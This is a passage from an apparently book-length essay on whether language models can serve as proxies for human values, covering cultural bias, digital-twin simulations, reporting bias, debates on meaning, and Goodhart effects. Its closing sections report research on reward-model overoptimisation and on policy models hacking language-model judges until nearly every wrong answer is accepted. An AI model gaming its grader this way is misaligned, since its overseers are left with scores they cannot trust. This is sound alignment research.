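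The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers gave God great importance and expressed pride in being a citizen of Great Britain, as the mixture account predicts for a model trained on different writers. But even Talkie was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, and no model came close to them.

Country points on this map are averages, and many Swedes are more secular and liberal than the average Swede, so a model that lies beyond Sweden may still express a view that some people hold. The comparison shows that the models' default answers resemble those of a fairly small part of humanity. The models may also know about the values of the rest, just as an atheist can describe a believer's values quite well. But early results from Atari's lab suggest that models predict the values of Western societies better than those of others,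 so their knowledge probably has some of the same bias.

### Conditioning on a group

Changing the language of a question is one of the simplest ways to change whose judgments a model represents. Hannah Waight and her colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. According to *The Economist*, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), the less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Conditioning on language shifted the answers, but toward the views of people whom the censors had allowed to publish.

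The language a model answers in is also a poor guide to whose moral views it represents. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with surveys of the corresponding populations. The answers varied with the language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. Answering in Spanish, for instance, could make a model sound less American without making its answer representative of people in Madrid or Lima.

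Researchers more often describe the group in the prompt. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, explain why this can misrepresent the group. Writers seldom state their identity, so when the training text mentions "a blind woman", the writer is often a sighted person describing someone else. A prompt that contains the phrase therefore makes the model draw more on what other people write about blind women, as well as on what blind women write. Standard training also rewards likely answers, which tends to hide differences within a group.

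One study compared the answers of four models with those of 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did. Someone who consulted such a model instead of blind people might mainly learn what sighted people imagine blindness is like.

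Models do better at predicting how groups differ on survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests whether a system that simulates groups within European countries gets the direction of their differences right, for example whether younger people support a policy more than older people. The system was right 84% of the time, compared with 81 to 83% for two recent Claude models given a few examples, and 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

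The study also measured the distance between predicted and real answers by adding up the differences in the share choosing each option and halving the total. If 60% of a group says yes and the model predicts 54%, the distance is 0.06. On questions it had not seen, from surveys like those in its training data, the system's average distance was 0.045. Using the national result as the prediction for every group gave 0.056. Predicting each group separately therefore reduced the error by only about a fifth, because most groups in a country answer most questions in similar ways. Even a perfect prediction for a group would not show what any one member thinks.

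### Conditioning on one person

Studies of individuals have produced headline results that seem to conflict. One project reported that simulated people matched real people's survey answers with 85% accuracy. Another found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the answers of real people and those of their "digital twins", language models given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer on that person's behalf.

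The more optimistic figure, 85%, comes from the original version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society. The team then gave a model each person's transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% is the share of answers the model got right divided by how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but it makes the number look larger.

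The team has since revised the study and now uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interviews, the model predicted participants' answers correctly 69.4% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the ratio is 87%. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone is correct 59.3% of the time, a ratio of 75%, so a method that ignores differences between people can reach most of the headline figure.

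Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built their twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each twin with its human. Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.83. The table puts the two projects side by side:

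| Information used | Park: exact matches | Peng: closeness | Peng: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 35% | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None about the individual | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Everything available | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | | |

(In the second row, Park's figure is for the most common answer, and Peng's are for the language model without a description of the person.)

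Park's original study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose a model gives the same answers for everyone: 7 when asked whether parents should love their children, 4 about taxes and 1 about stealing from friends. Nearly everyone's answers follow that pattern, so the correlation across questions will be high for almost everyone. But the correlation across people should count as zero, because the model's answers don't distinguish one person from another. The correlation across people is more relevant to whether conditioning captures an individual's views.

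The models in the two projects also had different tasks. In Park's best condition, the model used the interview and the person's answers to some survey questions to predict their answers to others in the same survey. Peng's twins had to use personality tests and economic puzzles to predict, for example, whether their human would share a particular news article. Park's task is closer to interpolation, since someone's view of abortion is a good clue to their view of divorce, though the team removed survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with one another. An ordinary statistical method that had access to other people's answers to each target question did about as well, at 72.6%, but the language model had the advantage of not needing those answers.

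Peng's twins resembled the model's default too closely. On average, their answers were 0.25 of the scale away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.18 from the answers the model gave without personal information and 0.13 from those it gave with demographics alone. They also varied less than people did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some reduction in variation is reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about someone should guess close to the average. If the correlation between guesses and answers is 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared errors vary a fifth as much as the answers. But a collection of such guesses misrepresents the population because it leaves out most of the people with unusual views.

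Personal information can help to rank people without bringing the predictions much closer to their answers. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, it raised the correlation between predictions and answers from 0.11 to 0.56, but the predictions were hardly any closer to the answers. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Giving a model more of a person's writing doesn't necessarily help it answer as that person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not steadily reduce the errors. The models did worst on people with very high or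 very low scores. When GPT-4 was given a person's actual personality scores, it could express some traits fairly consistently, particularly how outgoing or anxious the person was, so part of its difficulty seems to be inferring personality from casual writing.

Park's results are the best evidence so far that conditioning can capture something individual. Models given both an interview and a survey predicted what participants would say about themselves and society well enough to close about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. But when participants played economic games with real money, such as dividing it with a stranger, these rich descriptions brought no improvement over demographics. Across the five games, the simulated players also remained more rational than people.

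### What post-training does to the mixture

Nearly all of these simulations used models that had been through post-training, which makes a model much less like the original mixture. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes an account in which pre-training teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. In the mixture's notation, this puts nearly all of the starting weight on a single a. When a user asks for the opinions of a retired miner, the result may be the assistant's impression of a miner, which would help to explain why Peng's twins stayed so close to the default.

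Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. On average, the models rated the world lower than people did on all four scales, and their ratings varied less. The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the normal human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth, while the post-trained version scored significantly lower on how good, safe and alive the world is. The researchers suggest that training a model to anticipate harm may make it describe the world as more dangerous. This explanation is a guess based on one pair of models, and the human scores came from a self-selected and mostly American sample.

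Santurkar and colleagues had already found something similar in politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned further towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than its pre-trained models did. Their answers also varied less, and one model expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate found in hardly any large group of people.

The character that remains depends on the developer's choices, including who rates the answers, what instructions the raters receive and which principles go into a document like Anthropic's constitution. When *The Economist* asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. Another study, reported by PsyPost, tested models in the United Nations' six official languages and found that their ideological differences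 largely matched where their developers were based. Models that learned from much of the same internet text can therefore give different answers because their developers trained them differently afterward.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest the values used in training as developers replace human raters with language models. A model that learns from another model's judgments inherits their source, whether that is a mixture of people's judgments or a single character's.

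The assistant can still be a good adviser. Many people would rather take advice from a careful character with stated principles than from a random sample of the internet. But its judgments result from the developer's choices, so someone who wants to know what a particular population thinks may do better with a pre-trained model or a survey.

### A test of whether conditioning recovers a person

A model that mostly describes types of people can still score well on correlation and accuracy. A matching test would be harder to pass. Researchers could recruit 100 people of the same age, sex, education, income, religion and politics, interview each at length, and build a twin of each. Everyone would then answer a set of new questions, and a program would try to match each person's answers to the right twin. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time, and demographic stereotypes would not help because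 the same ones would apply to all 100 people. If the program could identify people from their twins nearly as often as from their own answers two weeks earlier, conditioning would have recovered most of what makes their answers individual.

A poor result could mean that the interviews don't contain the answers, since people have many thoughts they never express. To check this, the researchers could give the same transcripts to human readers who had never met the participants. If the readers predicted the participants' answers more accurately than the model did, the transcripts contained information that the model did not use. Post-training might also be responsible, so the test should include the pre-trained and post-trained versions of one model. Some of the questions should be real choices with something at stake, such as how much of a payment to give away, because Park's simulations were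 weakest on such choices.

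## What written text leaves out of a person's thinking

If the woodland owner kept a diary for forty years and a language model learned every word of it, the model would still lack whatever she never wrote down, and some of that might affect what she wants for her wood. Human thought involves more than language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes people who have lost most of their language after brain damage but can still do sums, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Text can miss parts of a person's world model for several unrelated reasons. People seldom mention the obvious, words may not connect a learner to the things they stand for, and writers often misunderstand themselves. Predicting everybody's text is also a different task from thinking as one person does.

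### What goes without saying

"Green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in the books that Google has digitised, because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for this kind of mismatch between the world and descriptions of it. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

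The number of times people write about a kind of event is

mentions = number of events × average mentions per event

In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. There were about 2.7 mentions for each motorcycle crash and 7,300 for each plane crash, though these figures are rough because the text also covers other years and countries. Someone who judged how often crashes happen by counting mentions would conclude that planes crash more often than motorcycles. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had information about famous people from that time.

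The distortion is partly useful for learning human values. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people also write about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire usually include the number of homes burned down, but not the number of chipmunks killed. A model could correctly infer from such reports that people care more about homes, but might also wrongly infer that nobody cares about the chipmunks.

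Text can imply obvious facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. "Not even his brother came to the funeral" implies that a brother would be expected to attend, which few people would bother to state.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour, a form of reporting bias, and that the language models of the time named typical colours no better than simple counts of phrases did. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu et al., 2022) repeated the test with larger models. On 198 objects with one typical colour, phrase counts gave the right answer 44% of the time, while the largest GPT-3 model reached 82% after seeing five examples. As models grew, their answers moved closer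 to people's judgments but not to the phrase counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised longer passages that state the colours, but either way this simple form of reporting bias largely disappeared from the models' answers with scale.

Some recent models make nearly the opposite mistake. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested how much of an object has to be coloured before people and models that accept images call it that colour. When only 20% of the picture had the object's usual colour, every model gave that colour for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white". The models did not make this mistake with plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed closely with people when there was very little colour, gave colour answers far more often than people at 20 to 40%. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand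 Images?* (2026) likewise found that most models it tested correctly identified the colours of unusually coloured objects only about 30% of the time. A model that can describe healthy woods well might therefore miss the signs that a particular wood is sick.

Training a model on pictures doesn't remove reporting bias, because people also leave things out of captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who captions a photograph "at the game today!" and would never think to count the 37 people in it. They expected captions to omit numbers, positions, what happened before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of about two billion described where one thing was relative to another.

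The team then tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, trained on different amounts of data and with different numbers of parameters. Scale did not improve performance on position or time, and it helped very little with absence. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Commercial models from 2024 did much better, with several above 95% on position, but their best score on absence was only 65%, on questions that people found trivial. This weakness could matter for values, because much of what people want is the absence of something, such as pain or fear, and captions rarely mention that no one in a photograph is afraid.

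People supply much more of the missing information when asked for it. When people captioned 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, two captions described something absent and two described what came before or after. When the instructions requested both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Kamath and colleagues have weaker evidence that such captions improve a model. Further training on data rich in counting raised one model's score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The approach still seems promising for values, because developers could ask people directly what they take for granted.

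### The octopus and the coconut

A more fundamental objection is that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone, however much text it is trained on. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and understanding as recovering that intent. They argue that a system trained only on text has access only to the expressions, so it cannot learn the relation.

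They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, although it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because such replies only need to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can only send something B used to say, like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has no useful answer.

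When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's models can give sensible advice. This weakens the prediction that a system trained on text would fail in an emergency, but the octopus had seen only two people's messages, while the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears. The catapult is a fairer test because it is a new device. Models can now often help with new devices too, which suggests that text conveys more about how ropes and coconuts behave than the thought experiment allows. But someone who defines meaning as Bender and Koller do can still deny that the models understand their own advice.

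In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. "Justice" has no object to point at, and we can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, because its relation to payment, letters and delivery makes it a stamp. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, but they regard reference as one optional part of a concept.

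This reply is persuasive for many values. Someone who knows how promises relate to trust, blame and forgiveness knows most of what there is to know about them. It is less convincing for pain, because pain's relations to other concepts seem to leave out the part people care about most.

Other philosophers argue that models' words do refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose own use goes back to Peano. A language model's words have the same kind of history, so a model may also be able to refer to Peano without any contact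 with him. The argument requires that models belong to our linguistic community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think a suitable causal link to the original text is enough for derivative meaning, like a photocopy's. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that reference can come from both such links and structure inside the model. He suggests that the reference of names depends more on the links, and that of colour words more on the structure. His evidence for the structure is that researchers can match words across languages without a dictionary by aligning the patterns of similarity that models learn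 in each.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structure matching something in the world represents it only if the system uses the structure and the match explains why the system succeeds. Networks arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive colours, but matching structures are easy to find, and this one may be a coincidence. The arrangement might also mirror how people talk about colours, and resemble the colours only because the talk does. In the woodland case, a network's activity would have to vary with the health of woods, and the network would have to draw on that activity to get its answers right.

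This debate matters less for a proxy than it may seem, because people can test whether a model's judgments are accurate without settling what reference is. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he thinks he knows about him is false. Similarly, a model's word "healthy" could refer to real health even if the model wrongly calls the artificial trees healthy.

### What people born blind know about colour

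People blind from birth offer a natural test of how much language can teach about a sense they lack. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by size, shape, texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed except on colour, which was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals' appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. They seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

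*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood very well how colour works. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about invented objects. Blind people had learned a theory of colour from language better than they had learned individual facts, such as the colour of bananas.

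Large language models now know the facts, as Liu and colleagues showed, but naming a banana's colour is weak evidence of the theory. Researchers could ask text-only models the same questions about invented objects. People can also know about colour without using it. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill reported in 2007 that even blind people who knew the colours of fruits and vegetables did not rely on them when judging which were alike. A similar lack of experience may explain some of the models' weakness on sensory features.

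These studies are encouraging for the proxy view, but blind people differ from a model trained only on text in an important way. They can relate a description of colour to plenty of experience from touching, tasting, hearing and acting in the world, none of which the model has.

### What writers don't know about themselves

Even a complete record of what people sincerely say about their choices would contain errors. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

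Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about why people do such things. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. A language model that had learned these shared ideas perfectly would also explain the choice among identical stockings by their quality, and would be wrong for the same reason.

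Jonathan Haidt found something similar in moral judgment. He and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and suffer no harm. Most people condemned it and gave reasons, such as the risk of birth defects, that the story had ruled out. After giving up these reasons, many kept their verdict and said they couldn't explain it. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons afterwards. Royzman, Kim and Leeman replied in 2015 that many participants don't believe the story's assurance that nothing bad would follow. If so, these participants had reasons that the interviewer had told them to disregard.

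If people are often wrong about why they choose and judge as they do, text contains their accounts of their latent variables and not the variables themselves. Piantadosi and Hill's work suggests that a good enough learner might still infer concepts that the writers could not have described, because those concepts produced the text. Astronomers can similarly infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention mathematical results showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the behaviour of a complicated system from a series of measurements of a single quantity. These results make the idea plausible, but they don't show that human writing contains enough information.

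For example, no shopper would write that she chose the stockings for their position, but a shop assistant might write that the pair on the right always sells out first. With enough such remarks, a model could learn about the effect even if no shopper understood it. But someone has to notice the pattern and think it worth writing down, so reporting bias limits this evidence too. Language models tend to treat people as more rational than they are, which is consistent with these gaps in written text. Centaur did better by learning from records of actual choices.

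Omitting the real cause of a choice from text isn't always a loss. The shopper doesn't care whether her stockings come from the right-hand side of a table. If she learned that position had influenced her, she would probably disown the effect and say that she cares about quality, which is the reason she mistakenly gave for her choice. Her account is therefore a fairly good guide to what she values, though a poor guide to her behaviour. Haidt's participants are a harder case, because it is unclear whether their values are better captured by the verdict they can't defend or by the principles they would use to defend it.

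### Knowing more than any reader

A language model learns to predict text by many people, using everything it retains. A person reading the same text has much less information to predict it from. People take longer to read words they don't expect, so psychologists can compare the two by checking how well a model's surprisal at each word predicts the time people spend on it. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word, and it is the quantity that pre-training reduces.

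Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022) found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* that, within two families of models, the better a model predicted text, the worse it fit reading times. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on names. In a 2023 follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, most models fit best after about two billion tokens of training and then diverged from human expectations.

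Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch between LLMs' predictions and people's to the models' memory. A model that has memorised where Elvis Presley was born will give "Tupelo" a very low surprisal in "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", while a reader who doesn't know the fact will find the word unexpected. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion tokens. Models also keep every earlier word of a long text available, while readers forget. Models have little trouble, too, with sentences like "The old man the boat", where most people first take "man" for a noun.

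Researchers have tried to make models more like human readers by training them on less text, giving recent words more weight, and spreading predictions over more alternatives. These changes can improve the fit to reading times, though nobody yet knows which form of forgetting is closest to the human one. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best-fitting models behave like simple statistics of short word sequences. It also cites evidence that much of the apparent effect of surprisal comes from how common each word is.

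How long someone looks at a word reveals little about their values, and larger models still predict deliberate judgments better than smaller ones. But the results show that getting better at predicting text can make a model's expectations less like a person's. To find out what would surprise the woodland owner, it is better to ask the model to predict her reaction than to rely on its own probabilities, because predicting her reaction requires accounting for what she doesn't know.

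In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) think the difference between models and people is much deeper. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and argue that language models have only a superficial counterpart to each. People perceive a scene, have memories and motives, and are corrected by the world and by one another. A model, they say, takes a random walk through possible next words, and its answer is true when likely words happen to match the facts. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", in which readers of a plausible answer feel they know something without having judged it.

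The warning about readers seems sound. But describing a model as a random walk doesn't explain how it computes the probability of each step, and that computation could include a detailed model of the world. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, changing an internal pattern for a concept changed the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models track only patterns in text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about motives. A person's judgment of a dying parent's care depends partly on love, fear and exhaustion, and a model can describe these without any of them affecting its judgment in the same way.

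### What other data could add

More ordinary text will probably do little to reduce the remaining reporting bias, because people will keep leaving out the same things. Direct questions work better, but only for omissions that somebody has thought to ask about. Kamath and colleagues found that asking for one kind of missing information did not elicit the other kinds.

Images and video can supply much of what text omits about how things look and move. Sensors and robots could add touch and the results of a system's own actions. None of these would give a model pain or tiredness, so it would still have to learn about those from people's descriptions and behaviour. The studies of blind people suggest that this may be enough to reason well about an experience one has never had.

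Records of what people do, such as purchases or choices in experiments, could correct some of their mistaken accounts of themselves. Brain recordings might also reveal influences that don't show up in what people say. But researchers usually learn what a pattern of brain activity means by matching it with what people report, see or do at the time. And while a recording might show that the position of the stockings affected a shopper's choice, it could not by itself show whether she would want a machine that shops for her to take position into account.

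## What happens when a system optimises against the model's judgments

Suppose a language model overcame most of these gaps and predicted the woodland owner's considered verdicts very well. A planning system could then draw up a thousand schemes for her wood and carry out the one the model scores highest. That scheme's score reflects some mixture of real merit and error in its favour, and the more schemes the system considers, the more of them the model will have badly overrated. A measure therefore tends to become less accurate when a system selects things for scoring well on it. Researchers call this the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

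### The best of a thousand options

The effect can be mild. Let V be a scheme's true value and U the model's score, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Schemes with a score of u then have an average true value of r × u. The highest of 1,000 scores is 3.24 on average, so the expected true value of the chosen scheme is

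r × 3.24

The highest of a million scores is 4.86 on average. This gives:

| Correlation | Value of the best of 1,000 | Value of the best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect proxy) | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| 0.95 | 3.08 | 4.62 |
| 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.45 |

A correlation of 0.71 is roughly what we get when the errors vary as much as the true values do. Selecting with that proxy still achieves 71% of the possible gain, and searching harder still helps. The scheme the owner chooses will be worse than its score of 3.24 suggests, but it will still be very good.

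This result holds only if the score tracks value as well among extreme schemes as among ordinary ones, and a correlation can't show whether it does. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about every scheme except one in a million, which it overrates by 100 standard deviations. Its correlation with true value is 0.995. If the system picks the best of 1,000 schemes, those schemes will almost never include an exception. Ten million schemes will include about ten, and the system will almost certainly choose the best of them. That scheme's true value will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, less than half of what the system would get by picking from only 1,000.

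### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where X is the error, and consider a system that accepts only options scoring at least t. As t rises without limit,

E[ V | X + V ≥ t ] → E[ V ]

so the accepted options end up no better than average. The proof requires four conditions:

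- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- For some number p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

The third condition is that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one enormous error rather than two fairly large ones. The fourth is that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values.

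For example, let V be normal as before, and let the error exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The table compares this with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1:

| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

When the model's errors are heavy-tailed, moderate selection for high scores helps, but strict selection loses the benefit. A scheme that is truly 10 standard deviations above average is so rare that a score that high is nearly always an error.

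Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected true value rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that the error X and the true value V are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition. When the researchers examined the scores from two open reward models, most of the results looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

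Even when errors have light tails, optimisation can fail if the errors depend on the true value. In one example, the errors average zero at every level of value, but they have a variance of 4 for middling options (V between −1 and 1) and are zero for all others. The proxy is therefore perfect for excellent and terrible options, but it still fails at high thresholds because nearly every option that passes is a middling one with a large positive error. In practice, errors seem unlikely to be independent of the true value. For instance, a model that has learned to associate dense green foliage with health will make its largest errors on bad schemes that produce such foliage.

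### Measuring the decline

To find out when optimisation stops helping, researchers need to know how good many answers really are, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They called it the gold model because they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

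In one method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The team measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares how often the optimised system and the original one produce each answer x:

KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the optimised system and Q the original. For best-of-n this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

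R(d) = d ( α − β d )

The first coefficient, α, is the initial rate of improvement from optimisation. The second, β, determines how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), falls back to zero at d = α/β, and is negative beyond that. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, where choosing from about 200 billion answers is no better than taking the first one.

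Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They attribute β mainly to answers that are unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

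The gold model in these experiments learned from human ratings, so it has its own errors. The experiments can't detect cases where it and the proxy are both wrong about what people want. Real overoptimisation could therefore be worse than the experiments measured.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They proved that, if true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

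σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and a system that keeps optimising is mostly selecting errors.

In the experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score it reached grew slowly, closely following the square root of log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that score by only about 41%. Developers can't expect to make a proxy safe for much stronger optimisation just by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

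### Language models as judges under pressure

Language-model judges should bring more knowledge than a small reward model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested how reliable such judges remain during training, using school mathematics because the right answers are known. Wang rewarded two small language models when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's standard so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

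The results for the smaller model, which began with 33% of its answers correct, show the pattern:

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, no model's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one stayed at about 32%, with no clear gain, so the judges account for its decline but not for its failure to improve. These were small models on a narrow task, and a frontier model would be harder to fool about school arithmetic, but the woodland owner's questions are harder to judge and have no answer key.

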